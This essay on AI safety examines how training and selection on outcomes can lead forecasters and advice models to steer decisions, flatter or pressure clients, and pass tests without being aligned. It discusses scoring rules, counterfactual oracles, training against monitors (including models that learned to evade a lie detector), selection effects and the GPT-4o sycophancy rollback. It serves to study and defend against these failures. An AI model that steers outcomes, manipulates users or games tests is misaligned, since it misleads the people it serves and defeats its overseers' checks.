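All these designs limit the incentives that training creates. Everitt and colleagues analyze only such incentives and set aside the possibility that a trained model pursues goals of its own. For instance, earlier training might have left the savings model with a strong tendency to seek satisfied clients. If it learned from the firm's documents that satisfaction reports shape the reviewer, it might try to influence those reports even though no reward had ever encouraged it to.

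Changing the training signal doesn't remove such a goal. Training on the reviewer's scores discourages influence that lowers the score, such as openly pressuring clients. But suppose two answers both score 0.70, and one also encourages only happy clients to fill in the survey. Training doesn't discourage that answer, so the model could choose it because of a goal it already has.

To test for this, the firm could tell some copies of the model that client reports will change the reviewer, tell others that the reports have no effect, and compare the advice they give in otherwise identical simulated conversations. A difference would suggest that the model is trying to influence the corrections. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it isn't, because the model might not believe what the firm told it or might recognize the test.

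## Does an evaluator scored on outcomes gain a reason to steer them?

In the savings firm's loop, outcomes train the policy, but recalibration also trains the reviewer, or the consequence model it consults, to make forecasts that match what happened. Those forecasts influence what the firm does, and the firm sees results only for the actions it takes. An evaluator could therefore score better either by forecasting more accurately or by steering the firm towards actions whose results are easy to forecast.

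### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what it believes, and a worse one by reporting anything else. Squared error is a common example. If the forecast is *p*, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the loss is (*p* − *y*)². When the true probability of success is *q*, the expected loss is

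*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero only if the forecast is honest (*p* = *q*). Even an honest forecast doesn't remove the second term, which comes from uncertainty about the outcome. It is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and zero when either is certain.

Honesty is best only if the forecast can't change *q*. Most work on scoring rules takes for granted that it can't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper that states this assumption explicitly.

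### Two projects

Suppose a firm can fund Project A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or Project B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. Its consequence model has learned both probabilities, and the firm funds the project with the higher forecast.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project funded | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.09 |

The false forecast for A cuts the expected loss by more than half, and the firm never discovers the error because it never tries A. An audit wouldn't catch it either, because the model gives B a 10% chance and B succeeds one time in ten, which makes the model look perfectly calibrated. The model would score even better if the firm chose a project that was certain to fail.

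If the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, squared error included, can guarantee honest forecasts from a single forecaster. Othman and Sandholm proved this in 2010, as Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme case in *Decision Scoring Rules*, where the best action leads to one of ten outcomes with equal probability and a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. An expert scored with a version of squared error expects 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

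A forecaster paid for improving on an earlier forecast has a different reason to steer. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind can't succeed, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

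In the savings example, squared error favours pressing advice, which has an expected loss of 0.19 at a 75% satisfaction rate, compared with 0.24 for plain advice at 60%. If the policy presses only swayable clients and all of them are satisfied, the loss falls to zero. Scoring the evaluator on records of real benefit would remove this bias, because success rates of 60% and 40% give the same expected loss.

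### Trying every action

Researchers first studied this problem in *decision markets*, where experts forecast the result of each possible action and a decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose one. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty can be strictly best in such a market only if every action has some chance of being taken, since otherwise nothing tests the forecasts for the others. The decision-maker must also divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If *R*(*a*) is that probability and *L*(*a*) is the expected loss of the forecast for action *a*, the overall expected loss is

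Σ *R*(*a*) × *L*(*a*)/*R*(*a*) = Σ *L*(*a*).

The probabilities cancel, so changing which action the firm is likely to take no longer affects the expected score. The weights work like those for uneven audits. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

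Suppose the firm funds the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The table compares the expected losses.

| How the firm chooses and scores | Honest forecast for A (0.60) | False forecast for A (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Always funds the higher forecast | 0.240 | 0.090 |
| Funds it 90% of the time, no weights | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| Funds it 90% of the time, with weights | 0.330 | 0.633 |

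Random choice alone isn't enough, because the false forecast still wins without the weights. With them, honesty wins easily.

The drawback is that the firm funds the worse project one time in ten, which lowers its average success rate from 60% to 55%. Funding it one time in a hundred would lower the rate by only half a percentage point, but the firm would then have to multiply any loss on B by 100. The standard deviation of a single honest score is 0.10 if the firm always funds A and uses no weights. It rises to 0.8 with a 10% chance of funding B and to 2.6 with a 1% chance. Small probabilities also expose the decision-maker to large worst-case losses, according to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023).

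Hudson adds that people often can't credibly commit to taking a very bad action at random. The savings firm's model already samples its answers at random, so the firm could calculate the weights from the model's probabilities. But training makes poorly scored answers extremely rare, so their weights would be enormous.

### Giving the evaluator a share in the result

Another solution is to ask the expert for a recommendation and pay them more when the project does well. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this kind of payment rule a *decision scoring rule*. They show that any such rule that motivates the expert to make the best recommendation amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

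One such rule subtracts the squared error of the forecast from the evaluator's score and adds 1 for each success. An honest forecast for a project with success probability *q* then scores *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*² on average. That is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, so the evaluator does best by recommending A and forecasting it honestly, and the firm never has to fund B.

However, the rule can reward accuracy only about the expected value of the recommended action. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that rewarding accuracy about other details, such as the probability of a particular outcome, would again favour actions that are easy to predict. For example, the savings firm couldn't use the rule to get a separate honest forecast of how many clients a plan would ruin.

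A more serious drawback for the savings firm is that the bonus rewards the evaluator for favourable outcomes. If the firm pays the bonus for satisfied clients, the evaluator earns 0.36 for endorsing plain advice and 0.56 for endorsing pressing advice. Hudson objects that the decision-maker has to specify what counts as a good result, which is hard. This is less of a problem than it looks, because the firm only has to rate the results it sees. Hudson also objects that the method can fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's values or ability to report honestly, which applies directly to clients whom the adviser has flattered.

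### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's alternative uses two forecasters and rewards each one with its own accuracy score minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the firm towards a predictable project, because doing so raises both accuracy scores equally.

Suppose both forecasters report 0.05 for Project A when the true probability is 0.60. The firm funds B, and their scores cancel. If one forecaster switches to 0.60, and the firm believes the more favourable forecast for each project, it funds A. The honest forecaster's expected loss is then 0.24 and the other's is 0.54, so the honest one gains 0.30. Each forecaster therefore has a reason to abandon the shared false forecast. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring works, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentive by accident. The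 proofs assume that the forecasters know the true probabilities.

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions. The training deliberately gave the networks credit for influencing the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped improving early. Zero-sum scoring prevented this. It also reversed steering that networks had already learned. When it compared two different forecasts from the same network, it reversed the steering faster than training that only removed the credit for influencing decisions.

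### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also change the outcome of a single action. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, so it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions *performative*.

Perdomo and colleagues' formula for a simple case fits a savings firm that prints the consequence model's forecast above each piece of advice. Suppose a high forecast makes clients easier to satisfy, so that a forecast *f* leads to a satisfaction rate of 0.70 + 0.2(*f* − 0.5). A forecast of 0.70 then produces a rate of 0.74. If the firm refits the model to that rate and prints the new forecast, the rate rises to 0.748. With further refits, the forecast and the rate both settle at 0.75, which Perdomo and colleagues call a *performatively stable* point.

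But a forecast of 0.83 has a lower expected loss than the stable forecast of 0.75 (0.183 compared with 0.188). It raises the satisfaction rate to 0.77, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and this more than offsets the forecast being too high by nearly 0.07. In a later overview also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish between learning and steering. Refitting involves only learning, whereas minimizing the loss over every possible forecast also involves steering.

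*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. By the paper's formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each make the probability of a run exactly what they state, but none of them has the lowest expected squared error. A system that minimized that error would forecast that a run is certain, which would make a run 94.6% likely. That forecast has an expected squared error of 0.054, compared with 0.078 for the best of the low forecasts, about 3%.

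Oesterheld and colleagues also found scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that keep the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the truth. But these rules are impractical because they make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. No rule can give the same guarantee when there are three or more outcomes.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the forecast's influence instead. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, the developers hide the answer, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. Otherwise people read the answer and the reward is zero, so the system can't raise its reward by influencing readers. *Understanding Agent Incentives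 using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls these two cases reward mode and read mode.

The answer therefore describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. So a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for the ones people read.

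The developers also have to carry out the action they ask about in some of the cases where the answer is hidden. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone then tries the treatment without having read the answer. They can't put the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the first oracle might anticipate the second one's influence.

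A firm could apply this to the two projects by hiding the forecasts in 2% of cases and tossing a coin to decide which project to fund. It would pick those cases at random, as Christiano's counterfactual oversight does. If the firm scores the consequence model only on those cases, an honest forecast for A has an expected loss of 0.165 and the false one 0.316. The firm needs no large weights, and its average success rate falls by only half a percentage point, but it learns from only 2% of cases.

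### When the problem is absent

Most evaluators learn by ordinary regression on past cases, which minimizes Σ (*p*(*xᵢ*, *aᵢ*) − *yᵢ*)², where *p*(*xᵢ*, *aᵢ*) is the forecast for past situation *xᵢ* and action *aᵢ*, and *yᵢ* is the recorded outcome. The cases are already in the data, so no forecast can change them. If the data include both projects, a forecast of 0.05 for A fits badly. The evaluator gets no credit for changing which cases arise later, just as the policy gets no credit for influencing the next correction when the firm trains it in separate rounds.

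The incentive is also absent if the firm can observe the outcome whatever it decides. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that a developer can then score a recommendation against the outcome even when nobody follows it. A forecast of next year's interest rates would usually meet this condition, but a forecast of how a client will fare with particular advice would not.

Regression can still go wrong without an incentive to steer. If Project A fails in its first three trials, which has a 6% chance of happening, the evaluator may forecast no chance of success. The firm then stops funding A, so it collects no new data that could correct the mistake. Occasionally choosing at random helps here too.

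Repeated refitting can also settle at a bad stable point. In the bank example, it ends at 10% if the starting forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above. Neither endpoint is selected to serve a goal, which Oesterheld and colleagues consider safer than a system that picks the more predictable one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously also converges to stability.

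Hudson lists ways the incentive could return even if nobody trains the evaluator to influence decisions. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can affect the outcome. Selection among models can have the same effect as training. Suppose the firm lets two consequence models guide separate sets of projects for a year and keeps the one with the lower error. The honest model has an error of 0.24 and the one that steers towards B has 0.09, so the firm keeps the wrong model. Testing both models on the same cases, including some from each project, would avoid this.

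Reinforcement learning directly favours the false forecast for A if the firm acts on the evaluator's forecasts and uses the resulting accuracy scores to reinforce them. The firm can avoid this by using live decisions only to collect data, then fitting the evaluator to the data by regression.

### Tests with language models

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) points out that a decision-maker can miss something important even when every forecast is honest, if the list of outcomes is too coarse. In its example, a company values the result of running a software system at 10 if the system exceeds its target, 9 if it meets it, 5 for a minor failure and 0 for a major one. With separate forecasts for all four outcomes, keeping the old system has an expected value of 7.60, against 7.45 for a new one. If the forecasts combine the two kinds of failure and the company values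 any failure at 2.5, the new system looks better, at 7.83 against 7.10, because the combined forecast hides that most of the new system's failures are major.

Their solution again uses two models. The first proposes a short list of outcomes, and the second may split them more finely. If the finer list changes the decision, the second model gains reward and the first loses reward. In one application, language models chose small sets of software tests that let a weaker judge decide which of two programs was better. This shows how to get relevant information from a model, but it doesn't test whether a model will steer decisions towards predictable results. For the savings firm, a second model could point out that "dissatisfied" covers both mildly disappointed clients and ruined ones.

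*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the incentive problem more closely. It studies language-model agents whose reports determine how a system allocates a scarce resource, and proposes combining occasional audits with payments that make it less profitable to change the allocation by misreporting.

Developers already use consequence models to guide AI research. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model predicts how well proposed experiments will work, and the system adds the real results of a few top-rated proposals to the records the model reads. The model's parameters don't change, so this process can't train it to steer. But because the new records come only from proposals the model rated highly, they can reveal proposals it overrated, while those it underrated may never be tested. Running a few randomly chosen proposals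 as well would help find the underrated ones.

There seems to be no published test of whether a language model learns to steer when developers train it on the accuracy of forecasts that determine decisions. A test based on the two-project example would need few resources. Researchers could use reinforcement learning to train a model to minimize the squared error of its forecasts on many such choices, with and without inverse weights, and then compare its forecasts for the rejected projects with the true probabilities.

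## Is it safer to use outcomes only to accept or reject a trained model?

The most restricted design is the acceptance test, in which the savings firm tries a finished model on a group of clients, then either deploys it or discards it and trains another. Outcomes don't change the reviewer's scores, so the reviewer can't learn to approve of advice that presses clients through being refitted to those outcomes. But the firm still chooses models by their results, and enough rounds of this can have much the same effect as training on them.

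### Testing after training

Matt MacDermott argued for this design in 2025 with a short calculation, which also appears in a later essay, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, and one in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer has to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes.

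Now suppose the developer penalizes the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to make it pass without making it aligned. Training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at one in ten.

MacDermott gives the example of two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the question and waits around the corner, so the first passer-by looks up the answer before reaching him.

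The one-half figure follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, while the one-in-ten figure is a guess about how training behaves. Testing at the end helps little if few models are aligned and the test is weak. For example, if only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several independent tests help a great deal. A second test as good as the first would raise the earlier 50% chance to 90%.

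### Outcomes as the test

For the savings firm, the answer depends on which outcome record it uses. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model that gives plain advice, and the others produce models that press clients in ways the reviewer misses. The firm checks the bank statements of 41 clients per model and accepts the model if most of them are better off. Since 60% of clients benefit from plain advice and 40% from being pressed, the test judges each kind of model correctly about nine times in ten, as in MacDermott's example. With 1,000 clients per model, it would almost never be wrong.

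When the test uses satisfaction reports, it selects for manipulation instead of against it, even if outcomes are kept out of training. If the firm requires 70% of 1,000 clients to be satisfied, a plain model with a true rate of 60% has practically no chance of passing, while a pressing model with a rate of 75% nearly always passes. Even if only one training run in a hundred produced a pressing model, the firm would keep discarding plain models until it got a pressing one.

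### When a test does more good in training

A reply to MacDermott on the same forum pointed out that the final chance depends on two things:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned)/P(pass | misaligned).

Training on the test usually makes the last ratio worse, but it can improve the odds that a model is aligned before it takes the test. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made every model pass, the developer would end up with a 60% chance of an aligned model instead of 50%, and would need only one training run. This could happen if the test is hard to fake early in training, while the model is still weak, and the habits learned at that stage last. The reply compares this to cultural tests of character that work on children but often fail on adults.

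Some experimental evidence supports the reply. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes work by the research group FAR, which used a lie detector to help label training data for language models. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or when training kept them close to an honest starting model. Whether a test still works after models are trained on it therefore depends partly on how good the test is.

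A commenter also objected that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model fails MacDermott's test and the second passes, the two results cancel, and the chance of alignment is back to 10%. If five models fail before one passes, the chance is about one in 59,000. MacDermott agreed that testing only matters when some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy. A developer should therefore count the failures as evidence too.

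*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some tests in training and saving others for the end. It cites the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's suggestion to train against a fixed detector of bad behaviour and then build a new one for the final check. This works only if the two detectors tend to miss different things. The savings firm would gain little from a second panel of reviewers who overlook the same kinds of pressure as the first. Bank statements are a better choice for the final test because they don't depend on anyone noticing the pressure.

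### Selection among short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that selection can bring back an incentive that training had removed, although MacDermott's later argument makes selection look much gentler than training. Their experiments usually selected learners through *population-based training*, which trains many short-sighted learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

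In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step and removes the other number's variance on the next. Ordinary training did not produce such predictions, but population-based training with large populations often did.

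The second test was the cooperation game described earlier. Larger populations and more frequent selection made learners cooperate more, which the researchers didn't want. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to cooperate, and selection then copies it.

Population-based training encouraged cooperation even when it selected learners after every step, so that later rewards could not affect the selection. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. The same pattern misled the Q-learning agents. A short test period therefore doesn't prevent the problem. If the savings firm gave each candidate model its own clients for a year and compared only the last month's satisfaction, it would favour a model that had spent eleven months getting its clients used to flattery.

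Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Twenty recommenders learned to predict which article a user would click. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. When the recommenders were selected for accuracy, they learned faster and predicted better, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. At the same accuracy, selection caused more change only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so a weak model may show no sign of the problem.

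The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners through copies of the environment. It brought results in both simple tests close to normal, although small populations with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a larger set of Q-learning runs, ten of 30 learned to cooperate without swapping, and none did with it. The remedy failed in the news simulation, probably because the copies became so different that each needed different recommendations.

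The savings firm could try this by giving each client advice from a different candidate every month. If one model made its clients more receptive to advice, other candidates would then get the benefit in later months. But swapping does nothing about flattery that works within the same conversation.

### Counting the selection

The two results are consistent once we account for how much selection each scheme applies. Choosing the best of 20 models conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information about outcomes, and makes any given trait at most 20 times as likely in the chosen model as in a randomly drawn candidate. If one model in a thousand manipulates clients, the chosen model will do so with a probability of at most 2%, however much manipulation improves the measured outcomes. If one in ten does, the probability can reach 88%, which is the chance that at least one of the 20 candidates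 manipulates clients.

Population-based training repeats the selection and continues training from the winners. Suppose one learner in a population of 1,000 has a trait that always puts it in the best fifth. The number of learners with the trait doubles at each selection until they fill the best fifth. After that, they replace another fifth of the population each time, and all 1,000 have the trait after 12 selections.

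This gives the savings firm another reason to restart each new model from a clean version. If it does, a round of 20 candidates can multiply the frequency of a trait by at most 20. If each round starts from the previous winner instead, ten rounds could in principle multiply it by up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. Restarting doesn't remove the effect entirely, because engineers who study why a model failed will use what they learn in the next one. MacDermott concedes that real developers search this way rather than drawing ideas at random.

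Companies that update a deployed product usually build on the last version. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares this to evolution, in which only the changes that keep users coming back survive. It estimates one bit of selection per proposed update and says this probably hasn't shaped models much so far. But it also counts 92 changes to the programming assistant Claude Code in October 2025. If a test of user retention decided each one, that would be up to 92 bits of selection in a month.

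*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) modelled many generations of such selection. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and a score on an alignment test. Models with higher test scores leave more copies. In one version, 10% of the initial beliefs came from a group designed to be harmful but score well, and 32% of the final beliefs were harmful but high-scoring. The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because some initial beliefs from other groups could also count as harmful but high-scoring. In the simulation, deception fell significantly only when the tests changed over time and the evaluator also improved.

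Selection can also favour motives that no reward encouraged. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that selection favours whatever causes a model to be kept, including its performance on tests that developers held back from training. A model that wants to be deployed for reasons of its own would behave well in the trial and pass. The firm can make this harder by hiding from the model which clients are in the trial group.

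### The winner is partly lucky

When a firm picks the model with the best measured result, that result tends to overstate the model's true performance, because the choice favors models that were lucky in testing. If 20 models are equally good and the firm tests them on separate groups of clients, the winner's measured result will be about 1.9 standard errors above its true one on average. With 1,000 clients per model and a true rate of 60%, the winner's measured rate will average about 63%. The overstatement is smaller if one model really is better than the rest. A fresh trial of the winner alone gives an unbiased figure.

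Public rankings of language models have the same problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4, and shows that publishing only the best of several variants inflates its rating. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a lead must be to be credible after this kind of selection. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so in the paper's examples, picking the best of 27 variants requires no larger a lead than picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated models. The savings firm can't lower its threshold in this way, because its candidates advise different clients and chance therefore affects each candidate's results independently.

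Yang and Chen also examined 394 cases on a public leaderboard where one model led the next. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming no hidden selection. So a firm that always keeps the top scorer may be choosing mostly by chance. Yang and Chen's guarantee also doesn't cover cases where developers use the test results to design the next variant.

### Reusing the same outcomes

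Outcomes that take a year to arrive are tempting to reuse. Testing new savings advice requires new clients, but the firm could test every new interest-rate model on the same past years, or use one audit sample to choose among many reviewers.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how checking against held-out data can go wrong. The experiment used 20,000 records, half for training and half for checking. Each had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no method could predict the label on new records more than 50% of the time. An analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction, and strongly enough, in both halves. About 500 attributes pass such a check by luck. The analyst combined 500 of them into a predictor that was right on more than 63% of the checking records.

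The analyst had used those records only to accept or reject attributes. Although each decision revealed very little about the sample's chance patterns, thousands together were enough to produce a convincing false result.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout, the sample set aside for checking. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.

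1. The algorithm calculates the quantity on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two agree to within a threshold, with some random noise added, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the figures were close.
3. If they disagree, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the same experiment, Thresholdout reported an accuracy within about 4 percentage points of the true 50%. It also let the analyst find a good predictor when 20 of the attributes carried information about the label.

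The savings firm has too few records for the formal guarantee. The theorem requires about 1.4 million records to answer 100 questions to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 records and less noise, but an audit of 1,000 records would still be small by comparison.

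A simpler rule may suit the firm better: stop at the first pass, and learn nothing from a failure except that it was a failure. Suppose a bad reviewer has one chance in 1,000 of passing a test by luck. Under this rule, there is only one possible history before each test, so the risk over ten tests is at most ten in 1,000. Without the rule, the risk can be much higher. Dwork and colleagues prove that if earlier answers contain *k* bits, the risk that the next result is a fluke can grow by a factor of up to 2ᵏ. After ten pass-or-fail answers, that factor is 1,024, which guarantees nothing. The sample becomes unreliable much faster once engineers read the failed cases to see what went wrong.

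These methods protect only against luck, and not against satisfaction reports that flattery has inflated.

### GPT-4o's release tests

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a developer lets one test override another. The company launched the update because of its A/B test results, despite some expert testers' doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. The finished model did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of these measured sycophancy, and none of the testers specifically reported it.

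OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI called its decision to launch the update "the wrong call".

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, describes a clearer warning. It says the team responsible for the model's tone had found the version too sycophantic, but the version won its A/B tests because users came back more often. In both accounts, the users' response outweighed the experts' doubts.

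The episode doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because users' ratings were also part of the training reward. But it shows that a release test that measures much the same thing as the reward can miss a fault. Users' approval helped produce the flattery, so their approval in the A/B test was poor evidence that the model was sound. If 80% of flattering models and 60% of honest ones passed such a test, a pass would raise the probability that a model was flattering.

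OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems such as deception even when A/B tests look good. The savings firm could adopt the same rule and treat satisfaction as a minimum instead of a target. If it required only half of its clients to be satisfied, plain and pressing models would both pass, but a model that clients disliked would fail. The firm would then choose among the remaining models using bank statements and the judgments of auditors who read the conversations.
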